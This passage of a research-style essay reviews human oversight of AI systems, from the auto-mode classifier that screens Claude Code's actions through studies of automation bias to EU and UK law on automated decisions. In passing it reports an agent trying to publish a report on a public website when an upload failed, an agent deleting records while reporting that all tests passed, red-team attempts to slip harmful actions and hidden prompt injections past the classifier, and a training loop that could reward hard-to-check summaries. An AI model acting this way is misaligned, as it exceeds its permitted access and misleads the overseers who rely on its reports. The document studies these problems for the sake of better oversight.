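Some evidence suggests that users are right to trust agents more. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes. Success rates are also a poor measure of rare damage, since an agent can complete a task but delete something important in the process.

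Most actions are easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude did the classifying. At that rate, a task of 500 actions would include about four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to review carefully.

The figures suggest that many experienced users have moved from approving steps to judging plans and results. If they were catching as few dangerous commands as the testers did, they probably lost little safety by giving up approvals. The gain is less certain, because Anthropic's data don't show how many serious mistakes people catch by interrupting. Checking results also comes too late for an action that nobody can undo.

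### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents gradually make their users less able to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces plans, reasoning and output faster than anyone can read them, then asks for approval. The user loses track of the work, gets less practice at it and becomes less able to step in. Users also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to approve.

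The paper describes a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on how users respond. A tired user may approve a confident summary because it is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour summaries that discourage close reading, even if nobody intends this. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not show that it has affected a product. But an approval rate of 97% would be a poor training signal if users seldom read what they approve.

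Their evidence for lasting harm is weaker than their slogan suggests. It includes developers' complaints about tedious reviewing, research on other kinds of automation, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. The essay experiment can't show whether people who have supervised agents for a year catch fewer of the agents' mistakes, and studies of doctors and pilots don't establish how fast such skills fade. There is better evidence that attention falls within a single long session.

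Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise. This difference is real, but users seem to be adapting, at least by scrutinising plans more than single commands.

The paper proposes that developers limit what an agent may do without permission, require explicit checks before consequential actions, and group related changes so a person can review them together. Employers could give overseers breaks, have them do some of the work unaided, and choose people who don't benefit from approving the agent's work. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring is workplace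 surveillance and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder. They don't test their proposals.

### More actions than anyone could read

Anthropic's AI agents take too many actions for people to approve each one, even if reviewers never got tired. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform, according to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Software screened each action before it was taken, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000. At 30 seconds each, a billion checks in a month would require more than 50,000 full-time staff. Reviewing only the roughly 21,000 blocked actions would take about a dozen people, at five minutes each. Those reviews would show how often the software blocks harmless actions, but not how often it allows dangerous ones.

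Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that, by the company's measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, but did not work fully autonomously on any part of it. The paper also states that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures, which do not show how many hours staff spent managing agents. An older survey gives some idea of the effort involved. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that most of its employees could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, and that using it generally involved active supervision.

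Amazon argues that companies should stop relying on people to approve each action an AI agent takes. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares reviewers to hospital staff who gradually stop responding to alarms because most of them are false. He told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes the company's alternative, "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, and a log records which employee it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, that employee is responsible.

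This arrangement keeps someone answerable, but it prevents the outage mainly through the narrow permissions rather than the employee's responsibility. The arrangement could also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Holding an employee responsible is fair if they chose the agent's task and permissions, but much less fair if a manager told them to run 50 agents at once.

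Amazon and Anthropic both sell agents, which are worth more to customers who don't have to approve every step. Hembree notes Amazon's interest without dismissing Brandwine's argument. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic checking complete about 25% more code changes. The claim that people's attention declines is credible because psychologists had documented it long before either company had agents to sell. The companies' evidence for what should replace human approval warrants more caution.

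### Can another AI do the checking?

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used "auto mode" by default. A separate AI system, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

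Anthropic ran the classifier on the same dangerous commands that its testers had seen. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands. Having a tester review everything it allowed would have raised that to 89.6%. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The human check therefore helped least with actions the classifier had wrongly allowed, which are the ones the department in this report's example would most need it to catch.

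This comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's classifier evidently doesn't block everything, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

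Outside tests give mixed evidence on how much the classifier adds. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in outside content succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without any permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result.

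If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may have stopped paying attention and now has to judge the hardest cases. But these requests are rarer and more likely to be dangerous than ordinary ones, and people are better at spotting what they are looking for when it appears in a larger share of cases. The user may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers did, although Anthropic did not test this and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

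AI checkers can also rely too much on other tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. The models could have detected these errors by reading the code.

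One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true but only 64% when they gave a false assurance. False alarms about repaired code instead raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao then tested seven other models. False assurances swayed six of them more than false alarms did, and in the two most affected, the share of flaws found fell by 19 percentage points.

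When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each note, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. False assurances may be harder to check, because the checker has to establish that something is absent, but the model's main problem was that it often didn't check an assurance unless asked.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably fix the problem. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on code with misleading assurances from 64% to 82%, but the gain on new code was much smaller and could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better, raising deepseek-chat's accuracy on code it had not seen before from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could also have been chance.

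The experiment used short extracts of code and errors that Liu and Gao had invented, so the size of the effect may differ in real projects. It still suggests a weakness in using one AI to review another's report, because such reports are mostly assurances. A checker that accepted "all tests pass" would have missed the deleted address records, but it could have found them by comparing the report with the log of the agent's actions.

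## Which ways of arranging the work make human review effective?

A checker who has a log of an AI agent's actions can compare the agent's report with it. Most human reviewers have less to check against. A benefits officer, for example, gets a fraud score and a file, and the score can influence how they read the file. Researchers have therefore tried changing when reviewers see the machine's answer, what information comes with it and which cases they review.

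Almost anything that makes people more suspicious will help them catch more wrong advice, but it will often make them override more correct advice too, so we need to know how they handled both.

### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Someone who already has a view should notice when the advice conflicts with it and look for the reason.

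In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals. The workers had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under cognitive forcing, workers had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

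| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing undid just under half of the damage from wrong advice. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did worse when the advice was right. Since three in four suggestions were right, accuracy on those meals would have fallen from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any machine that was right more than about 79% of the time. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that the case for forcing weakens as the machine improves.

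The three kinds of forcing did not differ detectably. Workers who said they would like to use the system often did worse when its advice was wrong, so a department that chose a design based on staff preference could easily choose badly.

A more recent experiment found no benefit from cognitive forcing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but set its verdicts to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the verdict before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could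 change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On the first ten, the participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. On the rest, they did better than the AI but worse than people had done in their unaided first answers. The accuracy of those first answers stayed about the same throughout. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed some.

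On the last ten sounds, people who answered before seeing the AI's verdict got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. All ten verdicts were wrong, so people who answered first still ended up agreeing with the AI almost half the time. Based on the published averages, the gap between the groups could be anywhere from about 27 points to a slight difference in the other direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answering first failed to help than that it did harm. The researchers also paired these ten sounds with pictures of different recordings, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and this may have confused people.

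Participants lost confidence in their own first answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. That was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes the machine is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the doctor should expect their answers to differ in about 27% of cases, and the machine to be right in eight out of nine of those. But if the machine is always wrong, their answers will differ in 75% of cases, which is seven or eight cases in ten instead of two or three.

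Hospital software could keep count even if a busy doctor does not. Recording people's first answers may therefore help more with detecting a broken machine than with making individuals more critical. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions, because they can see patterns across many cases. They add that answering first may help doctors keep their skills but takes extra time.

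### Explanations that people can check

In practice, explaining why a machine reached its answer can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though the explanation should let reviewers tell good reasons from bad ones.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. With the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, accuracy was 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

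On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. For the law questions, the researchers wrote a logical-sounding argument for every wrong option, because no program could produce reasonable explanations. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

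Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people arguments for two answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A person who suspects that the AI is wrong still has to work out the right answer.

Explanations work better when they make the AI's advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. The researchers asked online workers to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some workers saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

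On small and medium mazes, drawing the path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it made them accept wrong exits less often. Following a line until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size.

The result depends on the path exposing every error, which the highlighted words in a beer review could not do. Similarly, in a Michigan fraud investigation, an investigator given the explanation "wages for the quarter, divided by 13 weeks" would have known exactly what to check, while "claimant earned wages in March" would merely have sounded convincing.

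Explanations can also change how people see an AI. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, gave 200 people a price-estimation task with advice from an AI, and showed some of them which features had influenced each estimate. They counted "negative consultations", in which someone drops a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and see it as more responsible for the result, and both were associated with more negative consultations.

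Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on changes from wrong decisions to right ones. They assigned explanations at random but could not do so with trust or feelings of responsibility, so something else may explain the association of these two with more errors. If they are right about responsibility, a department could do harm by adding explanations while leaving it unclear who is responsible for the decision.

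### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

Adding a warning takes almost no effort, so even a small benefit would justify one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong about ten, all with the same narrow 60–40 split. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified pictures of the type that the AI got wrong.

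| Experiment | What participants were told about errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
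| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise a machine's errors than its accuracy. The averages in the first experiment support this, but the difference between describing the machine as "20% wrong" and as "80% correct" was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning clearly reduced errors. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people without AI.

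The third experiment gives only weak evidence that warnings stop people from picking up an AI's errors. Once the AI was turned off, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than those who had never used it, while warned participants did not. But the direct test of the warning is the comparison between the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

People followed the AI's advice on pictures it got wrong even though most knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had its advice said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A warning that named the difficult type of picture might have worked better, since people would have known which pictures to check, but Vicente and Matute did not try one.

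In the first experiment, neither message made people noticeably worse at classifying the other pictures. But most of those pictures were so easy that almost nobody got them wrong, so warnings could still make people wrongly override decisions more often in harder work.

### Alerts that leave the answer to the person

A machine can point out that a decision is important instead of recommending an answer. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, compared these two kinds of help in games played by about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted the player that the moment was critical. Players also played some games without help.

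Both kinds of help led to better results than none. Showing players a move improved their immediate decision most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. After an alert, players slowed down, chose better moves and continued to play well.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after revealed moves the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. A player who finds a strong move has usually worked out what might come next, while one who copies it has not. One participant, quoted by INSEAD Knowledge, admitted becoming "lazy" and trusting the revealed moves without calculating.

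Some of the decline may instead occur because a strong engine's best move can lead to a position that the player doesn't know how to handle, as in the simulated chess teams. To test this, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a program on human games to predict which move would bring a player of a given strength the best result. Twenty players then played 600 games, each starting just after the engine's choice of move, the program's choice or the move from the original human game.

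Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the program's move than after the engine's. The gap exceeded 35 percentage points for the weakest players, but there was no difference for the strongest. The researchers had chosen positions where they expected a large gap. In simulations from ordinary positions, the program's move was only about two points better for weak players and 0.3 points better for strong ones.

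Participants in this experiment didn't choose their opening move, so reduced effort on that move can't explain the gap. The result supports the idea that good advice can put people in situations they can't manage. A benefits officer could have the same trouble after accepting a recommendation to use an obscure exemption, if the claimant then wrote to ask how it worked.

Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, but helped weaker players less. A player who can't find the right move gains little from knowing that a position is critical. Poulidis and colleagues recommend direct instructions when there is no time to think, as when two aircraft are about to collide.

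Chess engines are also unusually good at identifying critical moments, whereas a fraud model may be confident about its worst mistakes and raise no alert. If officers learn that problems usually trigger an alert, they may stop looking for problems in cases without one, which would lead to more omission errors.

### Giving difficult cases more attention

Triage means sorting cases so that some get more attention than others. Swedish radiologists tried it in MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in a breast-screening programme. The trial assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as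 a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also helped radiologists interpret the mammograms.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a rise of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False positives did not increase significantly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the number of readings fell by 44.2%. The average dropped from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so around one scan in nine got a second reader.

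Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. A better test is whether fewer women develop interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support in the trial's latest results. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. The paper also reports a significant 6.7% increase in sensitivity, while specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups.

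MASAI supports reducing human review of low-risk cases but not removing it, since a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also combined AI triage with AI help in reading the scans, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. That gives health services some reason to test leaving low-scoring scans to the software, but MASAI's results don't justify adopting that practice.

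Triage could also help by making cancers less rare among the scans that get most attention. Suppose there are six cancers in 1,000 scans, and the software gives its top score to 100 scans that include 87% of those cancers. About one in 19 of the top-scoring scans would then contain cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the few cancers in low-scoring scans would become even easier to miss. Those scans may also come with a reassuring verdict from the software, which made radiologists look less carefully in the eye-tracking study described earlier.

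The 87% comes from Norwegian screening data. The version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for cancers found by screening to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers almost unchanged. A hospital therefore needs to check its triage again after each update, because an improvement on one kind of cancer may not carry over to another.

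### Planting errors

Airports use a method called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. The X-ray system occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. A benefits department could do something similar by slipping files with known errors into the officers' queue.

Planting known errors lets a department measure how often its officers miss them. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 files, officers would have to process about 100,000 files to encounter 100 errors, and the records would not show the ones they missed. A department that plants 100 errors knows which ones its officers missed. If they catch 60, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. Anthropic detected its testers' lapses in the same way, by planting commands.

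Planted errors might also improve performance. If the department plants one error in every 50 files, officers will meet an error about every 48 files instead of every 1,000, and they will find out when they miss a planted one. But because rarity mainly affects how readily people report a target, planted errors should make officers readier to object to everything, including correct outputs. To measure how often officers wrongly object, the department would also have to check a sample of their overrides.

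The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because officers who learn to recognise them could score well while missing real errors. A department also can't plant a kind of error it hasn't thought of. It must remove the planted errors before they take effect, so that a test doesn't stop a family's payment.

### Comparing the effects

These arrangements affect different parts of the problem, and few studies measured all three of the things a department needs to know.

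| Arrangement | Catch rate | False override rate | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Rose from 8% to 27% with meals; no gain with heart sounds | Probably rose slightly with meals | An extra answer or a wait in every case |
| Explanations that argue for the answer | Fell with beer reviews and law questions | Fell on the same tasks | Extra reading |
| Explanations that expose errors | Rose on the hardest mazes | Probably falls, since correct answers are easier to confirm | Less than checking unaided |
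| Warnings | Rose by 16, 13 and 3 points in three experiments | No visible change in an easy task | A few seconds |
| Alerts without an answer | Not measured, but chess players chose better moves | Not measured | More thought at critical moments |
| Triage | More cancers found in MASAI | No significant rise in false positives, a related measure | 44% fewer readings |
| Planted errors | Measures it and may raise it | May raise it | About 2% more files at one in 50 |

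Triage has the best evidence from real work, and it is the only one of these arrangements shown to save much time. An invented example shows why saving time matters. A department has 50 hours of officers' time to review 10,000 claims, 200 of which the machine got wrong. The officers could spend 18 seconds on every claim, or three minutes on each of 1,000 claims selected by a triage program. Suppose those 1,000 claims include 120 of the errors, and officers catch 20% of the errors they review in 18 seconds and 60% of those they review in three minutes. Either way, they wrongly override 1% of the correct outputs they review.

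If officers review every claim, they repair 40 errors and introduce 98, but if they review only the selected claims, they repair 72 and introduce about nine. Selective review does better because officers have more time for each claim and can't introduce errors into the 8,920 correct outputs they don't review. But nobody sees the 80 errors in the other 9,000 claims, so the department would still need to spend some of its 50 hours checking a random sample of those claims.

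## What does the law demand of the human overseer?

A department whose officers review 1,000 of 10,000 claims leaves the other 9,000 to the machine. In the European Union this is lawful only under certain conditions, even if it is the best use of the officers' time. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions in which no person takes part. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what an overseer must be able to do, but those duties do not apply yet.

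### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A benefits department would probably need a law authorising it to decide those 9,000 claims automatically.

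The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, makes it harder for an organisation to argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated because an official signs each one.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

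The CJEU asked whether the score itself met the conditions of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The remaining question was whether the score affected OQ seriously enough. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

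The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have a right to an explanation of the score's logic but might not get one, because SCHUFA would not have to provide it and the bank could not, since banks generally don't have that information.

The judgment deals with nominal human involvement by treating the decision as made before the human acts. A bank employee who signs the refusal doesn't change how SCHUFA produced the score. But the judges did not examine what bank staff did, such as how long they spent on a file or whether they could lend to someone with a low score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the case depended on the factual finding about refusals. That finding only roughly indicates how much staff relied on the score, because careful staff who usually agreed with a reliable score would produce the same pattern as staff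 who read nothing. The difference hardly matters for OQ, who needs the explanation either way.

The judgment's implications are less clear for a benefits department that calculates its own scores. The department has all the information a claimant might ask for, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker, but the broad reading of "decision" could still apply. The judgment also did not ban credit scores. The case went back to the German court to determine whether national law authorises them. That court had doubted that it does, because the German provision covers the use of scores but not their creation.

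### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and AI used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The Act divides oversight duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. A company that sells a fraud model is a provider, and the benefits department that buys it is a deployer.

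According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table lists, with invented examples, what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | The officer knows that nobody tested the model on self-employed claimants |
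| Remain aware of automation bias | The officer knows that a high score can make an ordinary file look suspicious |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether a score of 92 means a 92% chance of fraud or a higher risk than 92% of claims |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The officer can pay a claim despite its score |
| Interrupt the system safely | The officer can halt automatic suspensions without halting payments |

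Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to "natural persons" who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A second AI system, like the classifier that screens Claude Code's actions, could not fill this role by itself.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

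### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The stated reasons are that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
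|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that belong to regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A provider that sells even one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A bank could therefore use an old scoring product for years without the oversight features that Article 14 requires. The rule also gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system easier to oversee.

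The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take steps to support that knowledge, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until December 2027, someone who objects to an automated decision in the EU will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Britain's different default

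Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, organisations may generally automate important decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The older restriction still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

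The British Act is more explicit than the GDPR about nominal reviewers. It counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and any assessment of whether involvement is meaningful must consider the extent to which the decision was reached through profiling. Officers at the Department for Work and Pensions who read a claim without seeing its fraud score would have a good case that their involvement is meaningful. But the department reportedly pauses payment on high-scoring claims before an officer looks at them, so a claimant might argue that the pause is a separate automated decision.

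The British approach moves human review of most decisions to after they are made, and requires it only if someone asks. This could be efficient, because disputed decisions probably contain more errors than undisputed ones. But it depends on people finding out about a decision and objecting in time. In Michigan, 85% of the fraud findings that a computer made alone and nobody appealed did not hold up.

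### Can overseers do what these rules ask?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate because an agency can answer any doubt about its algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it.

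The EDPS gives IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example of the second problem. IBM designed the system to recommend cancer treatments, but it sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect ones. Its providers relied on doctors to catch these mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The expectation that doctors would review its recommendations made it easier to put an unreliable product into hospitals.

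Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong if it means that reviewers never help. Doctors reading spinal X-rays corrected 86% of an AI's errors and were more accurate with it than the AI was alone. But a policy that requires a reviewer without requiring anyone to measure the results treats those doctors the same as reviewers who catch almost nothing. Green would make agencies show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Agencies are the right ones to bear this burden of proof, although they may struggle to test oversight realistically before a system is in use.

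Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make the narrower objection that the Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it, and providers control only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, trains the staff and decides what happens to someone who overrides the machine. Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a matching duty for deployers can plausibly be read into it, but a deployer could dispute that.

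They also warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The worry is reasonable, because people in experiments have followed a machine's wrong advice even when they knew it made mistakes. A notice on the benefits officer's screen would also do little about a caseload of 400 files a day.

Enforcing the duty would be difficult too. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision can't show that an officer was biased towards the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as very short times between approvals. Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. In one of their examples, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. But choosing one more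 woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. An overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the machine or may have correctly judged the list to be fair.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so providers may encourage overseers to override systems too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. That preference is defensible, but it can lead to unnecessary overrides that harm people.

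The Act's coverage also has a gap, because providers can assess for themselves whether a system for a listed use poses little enough risk to be exempt from the high-risk rules. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a system can influence people even if its maker didn't intend it to, and the duty concerning automation bias doesn't apply to systems exempted in this way.

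Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Standards could also require deployers to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch. Inspectors could then examine those figures instead of the overseers' state of mind, at least for decisions with a clear right answer.

### Why a human presence reassures people

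In-Mind's review article *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment, but doctors review the plans at only one of them. Most people would probably choose that hospital, and the article reports a growing number of studies in which people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. They may expect the human to catch errors, consider their circumstances, explain the result or take responsibility. Even a human with a purely symbolic role can make the process feel familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

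Patients usually can't see whether a doctor spent ten minutes or ten seconds reviewing a plan, so their trust can't depend much on how well the review works. Many people in these studies were imagining future uses of AI, and their attitudes may change with experience. Still, a hospital could win patients' trust by announcing a review that improves nothing. One of the AI Act's stated aims is to encourage people to adopt trustworthy AI, so it is especially important to check that the reviews patients rely on are real.

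### Someone to appeal to

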